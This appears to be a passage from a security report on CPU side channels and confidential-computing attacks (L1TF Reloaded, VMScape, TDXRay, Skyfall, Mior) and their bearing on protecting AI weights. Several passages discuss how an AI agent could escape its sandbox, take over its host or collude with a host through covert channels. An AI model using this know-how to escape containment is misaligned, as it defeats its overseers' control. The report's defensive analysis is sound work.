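### How speculation exposes data

Suppose the archive where Anna and Ben work hires a faster clerk, who starts on each request while a colleague checks whether the lawyer is allowed to make it. Anna may not read Ben's files, but she wants to know the sum in one of his settlements. Her own ten files, numbered 0 to 9, are in the basement. She asks the clerk to look up the first digit of Ben's sum and bring her the file of her own with that number. The clerk opens Ben's file, finds a 4 and brings Anna's file 4 up to the desk. The colleague then reports that the request is forbidden,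 so the clerk tells Anna nothing, but file 4 is still on the desk. When Anna asks for her ten files, nine take three minutes each and file 4 takes five seconds, so she knows the digit is 4. She can repeat this for each remaining digit, even if Ben is away.

When an attacker causes a flawed processor to read memory that the attacker isn't allowed to read, the read leaves a change in the cache that can reveal what the memory contained.

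Spectre, which researchers published in January 2018, exploits the branch predictor. An attacker influences the predictor so that more privileged software, such as the hypervisor, briefly runs the wrong code and loads data it otherwise wouldn't. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in how older Intel processors handle addresses, lets a guest's speculative instructions skip the second address translation, which the hypervisor controls, and read any data in the core's first-level cache, whoever owns it. Researchers reported L1TF to Intel on the day Spectre became public, according to VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam.

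### Why patches can leave the cause in place

Intel fixed L1TF in newer chips. On older ones, the only complete software fix is to turn off the processor's support for the second translation. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, explains that this slows virtual machines so much that cloud providers chose measures with less overhead. These leave the flaw in place and try to keep other people's data out of the cache whenever a guest could read it. This is harder because a core can run two programs at once.

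| Measures in place | What a malicious guest can still read |
|---|---|
| None | Data from the host and from other guests |
| Clearing the cache before a guest runs | The same, if another customer's guest shares the core |
| Clearing the cache and keeping different customers off the same core | Data from the host |
| Both of these, and pausing the rest of the core whenever the hypervisor runs | Little beyond its own data, but at a major cost in speed |

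Amazon and Google cleared the cache and kept different customers off the same core, but this still left the host's data exposed. Linux kernel developers knew of this gap but doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice, because the data is exposed only for short periods.

Developers dealt with Spectre piecemeal too, by finding and rewriting risky code. A Spectre attack needs code that loads a secret and then leaves a trace of it in the cache, as the clerk did by opening Ben's file and then fetching Anna's. Hertogh and colleagues call code that only loads the secret a "half-Spectre" fragment. Such code is very common and seemed harmless. In 2020 Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre fragments it could find from KVM, the Linux hypervisor that its cloud and Amazon's are based on.

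### L1TF Reloaded

Google had missed at least one fragment. Hertogh and colleagues used it to make the hypervisor load data from elsewhere in the machine into the cache, where their own guest could read it through L1TF. They named the attack L1TF Reloaded and disclosed it publicly in August 2025.

The researchers rented machines from Google and Amazon through ordinary customer accounts. Neither company told them anything about its hypervisor, so they worked out the details they needed by comparing leaked data with standard Linux on their own server. They reserved whole machines, with both companies' permission, to protect other customers. This meant they skipped the step of getting onto the same machine as another customer. The attack itself still ran under realistic conditions, because both companies confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software.

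The attack targeted a virtual machine running Nginx, a common web server, with its default settings. It was meant to steal the server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the website. It read about one byte per second. On Google Cloud, only about half the bytes were correct, compared with 95% on Amazon's cloud and standard Linux, because of a defence that Google has not made public.

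Despite these errors, the attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs on Google Cloud. The other three runs failed at an early step. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time was spent finding a starting point in the host's memory, which took 10.9 hours on average but ranged from half an hour to three days. Finding the victim's virtual machine took another 2.6 hours. Once the attack had located the web server, reading the key took about 24 minutes.

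These machines were mostly idle, so the researchers repeated the test with three more virtual machines that put extreme pressure on the cache, disk and network. They also sent the web server 100 requests per second. The attack succeeded in all ten runs, taking 15.2 hours on average. Background activity had defeated the older cache-timing methods on Cloud Run, but it made no significant difference here.

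On Amazon's cloud, the attack read host data revealing that two victim virtual machines existed, but it could not read their contents. Amazon keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's own address space, so an attacker cannot reach that memory by tricking the hypervisor into loading it. Hertogh and colleagues did not check whether guest data was exposed elsewhere, such as in the buffers that carry disk and network traffic. They also warn that harmless-looking host data can help an attacker exploit an ordinary bug in the hypervisor. This risk is more relevant to an AI agent trying to escape its virtual machine than to an attacker trying to steal a key.

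Neither company's monitoring detected the researchers during their several months of work on the two clouds, even though Google has monitored for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers and paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had given. Both companies have since installed a patch that removes the code fragment, and Google has added address space isolation, which normally keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach.

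The patch leaves L1TF in the processors, and another code fragment could replace the one it removed. Hertogh and colleagues doubt that developers can eliminate every such fragment, because each is just a routine check that a position lies within a list, followed by a read from that list.

The attacker needs full control of its own virtual machine but doesn't need access to the host or cooperation from the victim. An AI agent with administrator rights in its sandbox would start from the same position if the machine had an affected chip and lacked the newer defences.

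### VMScape

VMScape affects much newer processors. Linux Journal's *VMScape* lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5, Intel's Coffee Lake and certain others. Intel published its *VMSCAPE* announcement in September 2025, and Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the full paper, *VMScape*, in 2026.

After Spectre, processor makers added protections to stop guests from influencing branch predictions on the host, but these protections were incomplete. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes an attack on hypervisor software that runs on Linux as an ordinary program, such as QEMU, which provides a guest with its virtual disks, network cards and other devices. A malicious guest could influence the processor's predictions while this software ran, and so leak data from the host.

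OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the attack read 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. Disk-encryption keys are usually no longer than 64 bytes, which would take two seconds to read at that rate, so preparation and finding the key must have taken nearly all of the 18 minutes. Searching also took far longer than reading in L1TF Reloaded.

VMScape worked against the default configuration of KVM and QEMU without changes to the host's code. Its discoverers described it as the first Spectre attack from a guest to do so. The demonstration leaked the host's data, whereas L1TF Reloaded also read another guest's memory. Intel said that existing mitigations could stop the attack and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them.

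### Flaws disclosed in 2026

AMD's newest disclosures show that a processor's listed protections can be wrong. In July 2025, the company disclosed two flaws it called Transient Scheduler Attacks, which let an attacker infer data from how long instructions take. Researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich had found them. The Xen Project, which maintains a widely used hypervisor, says in *Xen Security Advisory XSA-471* that the flaws bypass existing protections.

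AMD initially said that these flaws did not affect its Zen 5 processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* reported in November 2026 that this was wrong. AMD now says that Zen 5, which includes its "Turin" server chips, is "impacted differently" from earlier generations. It also disclosed a third flaw, which may expose data in the first-level cache.

Google said it had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, and between virtual machines and the host. The flaws could still expose one program's data to another inside the same virtual machine. To prevent this, customers have to update the virtual machine's operating system, wait for Google to change the processor information that the virtual machine receives, and then stop and restart it. An operator who runs several agents as separate programs in one virtual machine would need to take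 these steps, because the hypervisor does not separate those programs from each other.

At the time of the report, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the third flaw only in its unstable branch. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, exploits gaps in the fixes for the earlier flaws, but it requires privileged control of the host.

In April 2026, the Xen Project's *Xen Security Advisory 488 v1* reported a flaw in AMD's division circuits that leaves data behind in the processor, which might let an attacker infer data belonging to other programs or virtual machines. Researchers at CISPA in Germany discovered it with a tool designed to search for such flaws.

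In August, CISPA researchers disclosed LoongLeak, a flaw in processors from the Chinese company Loongson. An ordinary program can use it to extract disk-encryption keys and password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that the attack also works from containers and virtual machines, and that it may expose the host's data.

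The researchers classify LoongLeak as an "architectural" leak, according to Frontier India's *China’s LoongArch Vulnerability Raises Questions Over Russia’s Irtysh Processors*. In such a leak, the processor returns the data as the normal result of an instruction, so the attacker does not have to reconstruct it from timing. Software cannot change this behaviour and can only keep secrets out of the first-level cache or stop two programs from running on a core at once. Loongson has issued an update that clears the cache on its 3A6000 model, with little effect on speed. Few organisations outside China use these chips, but the Chinese government encourages its public sector to buy domestic technology.

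### Isolation without a virtual machine

Some services separate their customers' programs with much weaker barriers than virtual machines. Cloudflare Workers can run scripts from tens of thousands of customers in a single operating-system process. The JavaScript engine keeps the scripts apart by controlling what each can refer to, an approach called language-level isolation. Scripts start quickly and cost little to run, but all of their data is in the memory of one process, so a speculative read can reach another customer's secrets without crossing a boundary between processes.

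Cloudflare knew about this risk, so it withheld precise clocks from the scripts and prevented them from building their own. In its own test, described in 2021, Cloudflare still leaked 120 bits per hour under ideal conditions. It then introduced a detector that moves suspicious scripts into separate processes. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation*, which presented the detector, said it fully mitigated leaks between customers. *Security model*, in Cloudflare's documentation, says that Workers resists "the entire range of Spectre-style attacks".

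A later test by Cloudflare staff and researchers at the University of Edinburgh contradicted this. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) leaked up to 12 bits per second on the production system with 99.16% accuracy, 360 times as fast as the earlier attack. They took a login token, which a website accepts as proof of a user's identity, from a victim script they had set up themselves. A 200-character token contains 1,600 bits, which would take more than 13 hours to leak at the old rate and just over two minutes at the new one.

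The attacking script was limited to JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in browsers, and it got its timings from a clock outside the script. Schwarzl and Pedersen write in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that getting into the same process as the victim was "quite trivial". The detector isolated scripts only after they had finished, but the attacking script could keep running for hours.

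Cloudflare has since improved the detector and begun using a processor feature that blocks one script's access to another's memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that this feature reduces the leakage without fully solving the problem. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw over the previous three years. Their result is relevant to confining an agent to a restricted language instead of a virtual machine, because removing native code and precise clocks made the attack harder but did not by itself protect the other scripts in the process.

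A related weakness affects just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions as the programs run. When a compiler replaces old code with new, the branch predictor may keep the old code's entry points, and the processor can briefly start running the new code in the wrong place. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) used this against a compiler inside the Linux kernel. The attack ran from a program on Linux and read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors with existing protections switched on. It recovered the hash of the administrator's password, which took minutes according to Underhill's *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (2026).

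VUSec's results for other software were less complete. In Firefox, which can hold data from several websites in the same process, the group estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second but did not build a full attack. It also examined Oracle's GraalVM, whose strictest sandbox adds a check to every memory access to block Spectre. The processor could skip the check, but GraalVM's own activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them. Linux developers and Oracle have released mitigations. The processor makers said the necessary hardware features already existed and software should use them.

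This attack is a reason to prefer virtual machines to containers for an untrusted agent. Containers share a kernel, so a leak from it could expose data belonging to all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the attack as VUSec demonstrated it would reach only that kernel's memory. The security of the host and other guests would still depend on the hypervisor and on protections against flaws such as L1TF and VMScape.

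### Are these attacks practical?

Security specialists have long disagreed about whether anyone would use such attacks outside a laboratory. According to VUSec, the main reasons for doubt are that the attacks require expert knowledge of processors and very advanced techniques, that they leak data slowly and unreliably, and that the attacker has to share a processor with the victim. The security company Kaspersky adds that earlier Spectre research did not explore a realistic attack scenario, but treats VMScape as an exception.

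Hertogh and colleagues designed their experiment to answer these doubts. They used production machines, ordinary accounts and a standard web server, and they did not know in advance how the hypervisor was configured. The attack recovered the private key in 35 of 38 runs on Google Cloud, which undermines the claim that such attacks are too unreliable. It read only one byte per second, but a private key is short enough to steal at that rate. Other attacks have been much faster in different settings. VUSec's *Training Solo* read Linux kernel memory at 17 kilobytes per second through a flaw in Intel processors that also weakens the isolation between guests and hypervisors.

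L1TF affects only old processors, but cloud providers keep hardware for years. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors might use affected chips, as might 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types. They could not tell how many machines this represents because the companies do not publish the numbers. VMScape and the Turin flaws show that newer chips have similar problems, although neither disclosure included a demonstration as complete as the theft of a web server's key from another guest.

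The length of the attack limits it more in some settings than in others. Fifteen hours is short compared with the life of a typical web server, which may run for months, but much longer than the life of an agent's sandbox that the operator deletes after an hour. A lucky run might find its starting point within half an hour, but it would still have to find the victim and read the key. Short-lived guests therefore offer more protection against L1TF Reloaded than against the cache attack on Cloud Run, which took 19 seconds once it was on the right machine.

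Companies that sell or run the affected systems tend to rate the danger as moderate. Google rated the Turin flaws "Medium", and AMD described attacks exploiting them as highly complex. *VSA-2026-010* (2026), from Vates, which sells software based on Xen, rated April's AMD flaw as moderate because its impact was limited or required unusual conditions. These ratings are reasonable for most customers, who have few secrets worth months of expert work to steal. The key that decrypts a leading AI model's weights may be worth far more, and it contains no more data than a web server's key.

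There are no known cases of criminals using these attacks. When Google announced the Turin flaws, none of the three was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and neither Google nor AMD reported any exploitation. But victims and cloud providers might not notice an attack. Amazon and Google failed to detect L1TF Reloaded even though they knew the researchers were testing it on their machines.

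Criminals also have easier options. Ordinary software bugs can give an attacker control of a system, and so can some processor flaws. The Xen Project's *Xen Security Advisory XSA-490* describes one in AMD's Zen 2 chips that could let a guest gain the host's privileges, which is far more useful to an attacker than reading a few bytes per second. The lack of known attacks is good evidence that ordinary criminals prefer other methods, but much weaker evidence about a state agency that wants a particular key and has already failed to get it by ordinary means.

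## What a hostile host can learn from a confidential virtual machine

A hostile host can learn far more about a confidential virtual machine than a neighbouring guest can, because the host controls when the virtual machine runs, which memory it uses and what runs beside it. The host can remove other programs that cause noise, and pause the virtual machine in the middle of an operation to see what has changed.

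Suppose Ben, the lawyer in the archive, now keeps his files in locked boxes that only he can open. The archive's manager wants to know which case Ben is working on, and he runs the building. He locks every storeroom, so Ben has to ask whenever he needs a different one, and the manager writes down which room it was. He keeps everyone else away from the desk, so any change in its ten slots must come from Ben. If he wants more detail, he calls Ben out of the room every few seconds and looks at the desk.

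The processor gives a hostile host several signals of this kind.

| Signal | What the host observes | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Page activity | Which 4-kilobyte page of memory the guest uses next | AMD and Intel |
| Cache activity | Which 64-byte pieces of memory the guest has used recently | AMD and Intel |
| Performance counters | How many instructions, branches and other events the guest's code produces | AMD |
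| Resource controls | How much data the guest moves between the cache and main memory | AMD |
| Visible ciphertext | Whether a 16-byte block of encrypted memory has changed, or has gone back to an earlier value | AMD |

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaks through pages and caches remain open on AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's similar architecture. When the paper came out, KVM did not yet support the Zen 5 countermeasures against leaks through the counters and the ciphertext.

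### Reading prompts on Intel TDX

Intel designed TDX to block some of these signals. The host cannot edit the guest's private address table or read its encrypted memory, and TDX tries to stop the host from interrupting the guest after every instruction. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, from the CISPA research centre, Google and the University of California San Diego, looked for signals the host could still observe.

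Researchers found that a host can still track which pages of memory a guest uses under Intel's TDX. TDX lets the host temporarily block parts of a guest's memory so that cloud operators can rearrange memory and move guests between machines. When the guest needs a blocked page, it stops, and the host learns which page it was. The host can get finer detail from the cache. If it tries to read protected memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the data, but the time this takes depends on whether the guest has used that memory recently and whether it read or wrote the data.

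The researchers first used these signals to recover a key from an older, table-based version of AES encryption, a standard benchmark for cache attacks. They then targeted a language model. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into words and parts of words and looks up a number for each one in a table. Each entry has its own place in memory, assigned by a public rule, so the order in which the tokenizer visits these places reveals the text.

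The researchers used a single recording of memory activity to reconstruct prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3. Text this close to the original would usually be easy to understand, though one wrong digit can make an account number useless. Running the model on a GPU with its own encrypted memory does not prevent the leak, because tokenization normally happens first on the central processor.

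All three Intel Xeon processors the researchers tested were affected, and these covered the current generations that support TDX. The guests ran unmodified Linux, but each had only one virtual processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers fixed the processors' clock speeds to reduce noise. A service that handles many prompts at once on many cores would probably be harder to track. But a hostile operator can also fix clock speeds and choose quiet conditions, so the controlled laboratory set-up is less of an objection here than it was for attacks by neighbours in a public cloud.

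An operator also needs to know how the victim's software behaves, and confidential services tend to make this easy to learn. Users can check an attestation report only if they know what software to expect, so providers publish the software in a form that others can reproduce. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can study a copy on its own machine beforehand.

Targeting a particular person is harder because a large service spreads requests over many machines. Some services also pass requests through a gateway run by another company. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would then need the gateway's help to steer a chosen victim to a compromised machine. An operator who will accept any user's prompts doesn't have this problem.

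In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel of the attack, along with companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The attack uses features specific to Intel, but AMD also responded in a security bulletin, *TDXRay* (2026). AMD placed the same kinds of technique outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, as it had with earlier studies.

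### Counters and single-stepping

Processors use special registers to count events such as cache misses and completed instructions. Operators use the counts to find what is slowing a machine down. Intel's older enclave design, SGX, stops the counters while an enclave runs, but SEV-SNP leaves them on. AMD reasoned that the counters could at most reveal which program a guest was running, and that customers want to hide their data rather than their code.

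In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues examined 335 kinds of event tracked by the processor's performance counters and found that a hypervisor could observe 228 of them while a confidential guest ran. They combined the counters with single-stepping, interrupting the guest so often that it completes only one instruction at a time. Comparing the counts before and after an instruction shows which way the program went at each "if". When that choice depends on a secret, the host learns part of the secret.

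The researchers' main target was Mbed TLS, an encryption library, running on a fully patched machine. They recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA private key by watching the library produce one digital signature. This worked for all ten keys they tried, in less than eight minutes each. The spy container on Cloud Run, by contrast, had to combine partial information from several signatures.

The researchers also attacked the six-digit login codes that a phone app generates. Guessing a code blindly takes about 500,000 attempts on average, but the host needed 31.1 after watching the guest check a code. The host could also recover the stored secret from which the app calculates every code, because the routine that decodes this secret takes different paths for different characters.

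The counters revealed leaks that ordinary timing measurements had missed. Some divisions take slightly longer than others, but earlier researchers had found the difference too small to exploit on AMD's Zen 3 processors. Gast and colleagues could exploit it with the counters to attack HQC, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, at a success rate of 99.5%.

The login-code library is a good example of ordinary software whose developers did not expect a hostile host. Gast and colleagues conclude that moving an entire virtual machine into this setting increases the attack surface, and that making all of its code constant-time is not feasible.

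A hostile host can also learn from the processor's power consumption. Gast and colleagues describe earlier work that used software power readings to infer which instructions an SEV-SNP guest was running, and sometimes to learn something about the data. AMD has published a bulletin on that research as well.

Intel's defence against single-stepping also had flaws. In October 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck disclosed TDXdown, an attack that uses those flaws to get around the defence. According to SecurityWeek's *New CounterSEVeillance and TDXDown Attacks Target AMD and Intel TEEs*, they combined it with a second technique, StumbleStepping, and recovered private keys for ECDSA, a common digital signature method.

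Intel updated TDX to stop TDXdown, rated the flaw low severity and said it posed "very little risk in real world environments". It considered StumbleStepping outside the scope of the defence. The low rating makes sense for customers who trust their cloud provider, but it is less convincing for those who chose TDX because they don't, since TDX is supposed to stop attackers who control the hypervisor.

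### Resource controls

Single-stepping slows a guest down a great deal, and someone might notice. *A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects on Side Channels*, by Neela, Fiedler and colleagues, found signals that don't require single-stepping. It tested the features that operators use to divide a machine's cache and memory bandwidth. The tests ran on a Zen 4 AMD EPYC server processor, with the attacks on a different core from the victim while the victim worked normally.

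One feature reports how much data a guest has moved between the cache and main memory, accurate to 64 bytes. Others limit how much cache or bandwidth a guest may use. A guest with less cache has to fetch data from main memory more often, so a host that limits the cache also strengthens the signal from the first feature.

| Target inside the confidential virtual machine | Result without limits | Best result with limits |
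|---|---|---|
| Timing of a remote user's keystrokes | F1 score of 89.1% | F1 score of 96% |
| Which of 20 popular websites a user visits | F1 score of 44.72% | F1 score of 72.10% |
| Covert channel through the bandwidth limit | No channel | 205 bytes per second |

The F1 score measures accuracy, counting both missed events and false alarms. The keystroke attack worked on a user more than 7,000 kilometres from the server. It revealed when the user pressed a key, to within about a tenth of a second, but not which key. In the website test, the model of the user's behaviour also had to handle sites outside the 20. An attack on RSA encryption also worked, using a well-known method that needs only a hint about how a server handled each message.

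These results are weaker than those from single-stepping. Nobody could read a prompt from keystroke timings alone, and an F1 score of 72% on 20 websites means many mistakes. The researchers also isolated the group of cores they tested and changed a firmware setting that would have added noise, although a hostile operator could do both. But the signals come from features that clouds need, and Neela and colleagues think closing the leaks will most likely require new hardware.

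### Visible ciphertext and colluding programs

SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and the result depends on both the data and its address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext doesn't learn the data directly, but it can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier value. TDX and Arm's design prevent the host from reading encrypted memory, so this channel is specific to AMD.

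*SNPeek*, a toolkit by Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, measures leaks from SEV-SNP guests through ciphertext, pages, caches and counters. They tested it on three kinds of service that use confidential virtual machines to protect people's privacy. One lets users look up a database record without revealing which record they wanted. The safest versions of this service keep shuffling the data, so that the pattern of memory accesses reveals nothing, and take the same time for every request. Even one of these leaked on SEV-SNP, because the host could tell from the ciphertext which values had changed.

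The second service is meant to find common entries in data from large numbers of phones, such as frequently visited places, without exposing any one person's data. Google uses a system like this. The open-source implementation that the researchers tested behaved differently depending on the data it received, which gave the host information about individual contributions. The host can make this leak worse by adding made-up contributions.

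Success is harder to judge in such cases than when an attacker recovers a key, because a guess can be right without any leak. If 30% of people visit the same website, an attacker who always names that website will be right 30% of the time. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues therefore measure how much the side channel improves on the best guess an attacker could make without it. The same caution applies to recovered prompts, since some words in a prompt are easy to predict.

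The third service runs outsiders' short programs on private data. In the test, such a program passed data to the hypervisor through a covert channel at 497 kilobits per second or more. At that rate, sending a 500-character prompt takes less than a hundredth of a second.

The sender in this experiment was inside the guest, had access to the private data and was cooperating with the host, so this figure is not comparable with the others in this section, which measure what a host can learn by watching. But the experiment comes close to the collusion between an agent and its host that Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to resist. The host was the receiver, and the sender was a WebAssembly program, which is more restricted than the native code most agents can run.

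### Skyfall

Skyfall, made public in November 2026, reads data left behind in the processor instead of inferring it from a guest's behaviour. A team from ETH Zurich and Google found it by building on the Transient Scheduler Attacks that AMD had disclosed the year before. When a confidential guest fails to start, the processor has already loaded part of the guest's saved state into the cache and does not clean it up as usual. A hostile hypervisor can cause this failure and recover the data, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

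In this way the team obtained a disk-encryption key and the contents of a guest's registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. According to *SKYFALL*, the same flaw also exposed decrypted updates to the processor's internal code and the protected memory of a mode reserved for firmware, neither of which is related to guests.

Skyfall mainly gives the host access to a guest's saved registers, with very limited access to the guest's memory. A secret therefore usually has to be in the registers when they are saved. To demonstrate this with a disk key, the researchers altered the guest's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not do that to a guest whose owner checks its attestation report. The researchers say a hypervisor could instead single-step the guest to the same point. This is plausible given what Gast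 and colleagues achieved, but the researchers did not demonstrate it.

A disk-encryption key fits in a few registers, and an attacker who obtains it may be able to read everything on the disk. AMD treated Skyfall as a vulnerability, but not the leaks through pages and caches. It lists new processor code dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send firmware to server makers in November.

### When the protection itself fails

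Another group of attacks breaks the protection itself, so the host can read the guest's memory directly or change what the guest does. Researchers have found several of these in SEV-SNP since 2025.

Several attacks target the table in which SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory. The chip's security processor fills in this table when the machine turns the protection on, and until it has finished, the table cannot fully protect itself. *RMPocalypse* showed that overwriting just 8 bytes during this period compromises the whole table. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found the flaw, which received a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. In *Fabricked* (2026), the security processor's writes went to the wrong place, so the table never received its proper contents.

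XCA's *Mior* (2026), from another ETH Zurich team with some of the same members, misdirects the writes in a different way. In tests on a Zen 5 processor, the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The host could then read and alter a guest's memory, and could make a malicious guest produce the attestation report of a harmless one.

The other two attacks work differently. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages around in memory to mount a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker has chosen data encrypted and compares the result with the victim's ciphertext. It is the closest of the five to a side channel, because the host has to work out the data by comparison. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) changed a guest's stack pointer, which a program uses to find its working data and the place to continue after finishing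 a routine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* traces that flaw to an internal setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles | Hypervisor | Reveals guest data through comparison of ciphertexts | Hiding the ciphertext from the host should remove what the attack compares |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, on a core that runs two programs at once | Corrupts the guest's execution | AMD has released mitigations |
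| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor, while SEV-SNP is being set up | Reads and changes guest memory; forges attestation | Firmware updates from AMD |
| Fabricked | Control of the host, while SEV-SNP is being set up | Reads guest memory; forges attestation | Firmware for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS, plus an attached device such as a graphics card | Reads and changes guest memory; forges attestation | Firmware dated August 2026, with a further update for server makers planned for December |

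An operator who owns the server can replace the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, so needing control of it is not a serious obstacle. AMD also treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model. None of the five attacks requires the customer to make a mistake.

The fixes for the attacks on the table have taken time, and each has covered only one way of corrupting it. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the details became public in April 2026, according to Uko's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. Customers had no way of knowing about it during those eight months. Mior, a separate flaw that the Fabricked fix does not address, became public in November, before AMD was due to give server makers the last part of the fix for it. Mior also worked with ciphertext hiding switched on.

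Related attacks suggest that the connections around AMD's security processor are a general weak point. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that tricks the security processor into writing values the attacker chooses. XCA describes another, Staleus, which needs only software and succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips tested. Most of this work comes from a single university group that concentrates on AMD, so the larger number of published failures for AMD is poor evidence that Intel's design is safer.

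### What this means for weights and for contained agents

Every result in this section requires control of the host. The cloud provider is the most obvious party with that control. SecurityWeek adds state-sponsored groups, particularly in their own country, where they may be able to make a provider cooperate, and other well-funded attackers who can break into the host. A dishonest employee with the right access could also control it. All of them can attack from software without opening the server.

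For someone who wants a model's weights, the leaks are most useful for stealing keys. TDXRay recovered prompts, and the other studies recovered signing keys, login codes or personal data, but none extracted weights. However, a developer who stores encrypted weights on a rented server must eventually bring the decryption key into the confidential virtual machine, and a host that learns the key can then decrypt the stored copy. The key's exposure depends on the software that handles it. Well-written constant-time code should protect the key against most of what the host sees through pages, caches and counters, but it offers less protection against visible ciphertext or Skyfall.

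A failure of the protection itself is a bigger danger. If the host can read all of a guest's memory, it can copy any weights stored there without inferring anything. Forged attestation may be worse still. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key service would send the decryption key to a malicious guest that presented a convincing forged report. AMD's chips sign their reports with a key tied to the firmware version, so an owner can reject machines with outdated firmware. This only helps once a fix exists and the server maker has delivered it.

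An AI agent confined to a guest can't block another guest's pages, interrupt it, read the host's counters or change the BIOS, even with administrator rights inside its own virtual machine. To learn about a confidential virtual machine on the same hardware, it would have to rely on the much weaker signals available to any neighbouring guest. It could exploit the host's view only if it had first taken over the host or had the operator's help.

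An agent running in a guest might be able to take over its host. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reports that researchers used an ordinary bug in KVM to read 127 gigabytes of a host's memory at the cloud provider DigitalOcean from inside a guest. The bug affected AMD machines that let guests run virtual machines of their own. An agent with such a bug could read ordinary guests' data without side channels. A confidential guest's memory would still be encrypted, and to get at it the agent would need to control the host's hypervisor, not only read the host's memory. It would then be a hostile host, with the same opportunities as a dishonest operator. This is a reason to keep untrusted agents off the machines that hold valuable weights, even when the weights are in a confidential virtual machine.

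## Physical attacks on encrypted memory and attestation

Intel's TDX stops host software from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, and AMD's Zen 5 processors can do the same. These controls apply only to requests that go through the processor. Anyone who can record the signals on the wires between the processor and the memory chips still gets a copy of the encrypted data. In 2025, researchers with cheap equipment used such recordings to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD servers.

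### What repetition reveals

Intel's server processors, like AMD's, use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel (2026) calls the method a codebook in its technical paper on memory protection.

Suppose a clinic runs a program in a confidential virtual machine that writes each patient's test result, "positive" or "negative", to the same memory address. Someone recording the memory bus sees one ciphertext for most patients and a different one for a few. They can't decrypt either, but they can guess that the rarer one means "positive". If they already know one patient's result, they can be sure which is which and read every later result written to that address.

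Because the ciphertext also depends on the address, the observer needs a new codebook for each location. A codebook is practical only when a location is likely to hold one of a few values. Intel's processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of random data has so many possible values that it almost never repeats. According to Intel, the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, but not from someone who can watch it change.

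Model weights should be fairly safe from this kind of observation. A server usually writes them to memory once, when it loads the model, and few blocks would match anything the observer could already identify. Encryption keys are more exposed, even though they are random, because programs often process them a few bits at a time, and each piece has only a few possible values.

Constant-time code doesn't solve this problem, because the program may still write the same values repeatedly, which produces the same ciphertexts.

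### Why designers accepted it

Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness. They varied the encryption at every write, so storing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) attributes Intel's decision to discontinue that design partly to its performance.

To vary the encryption, the processor must store an extra number for each piece of memory and look it up when it reads the data. If every 64-byte piece had an 8-byte counter, for example, a server with one terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for the counters. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the change to deterministic encryption helped raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A one-terabyte model would have been about 2,000 times the size of the old limit.

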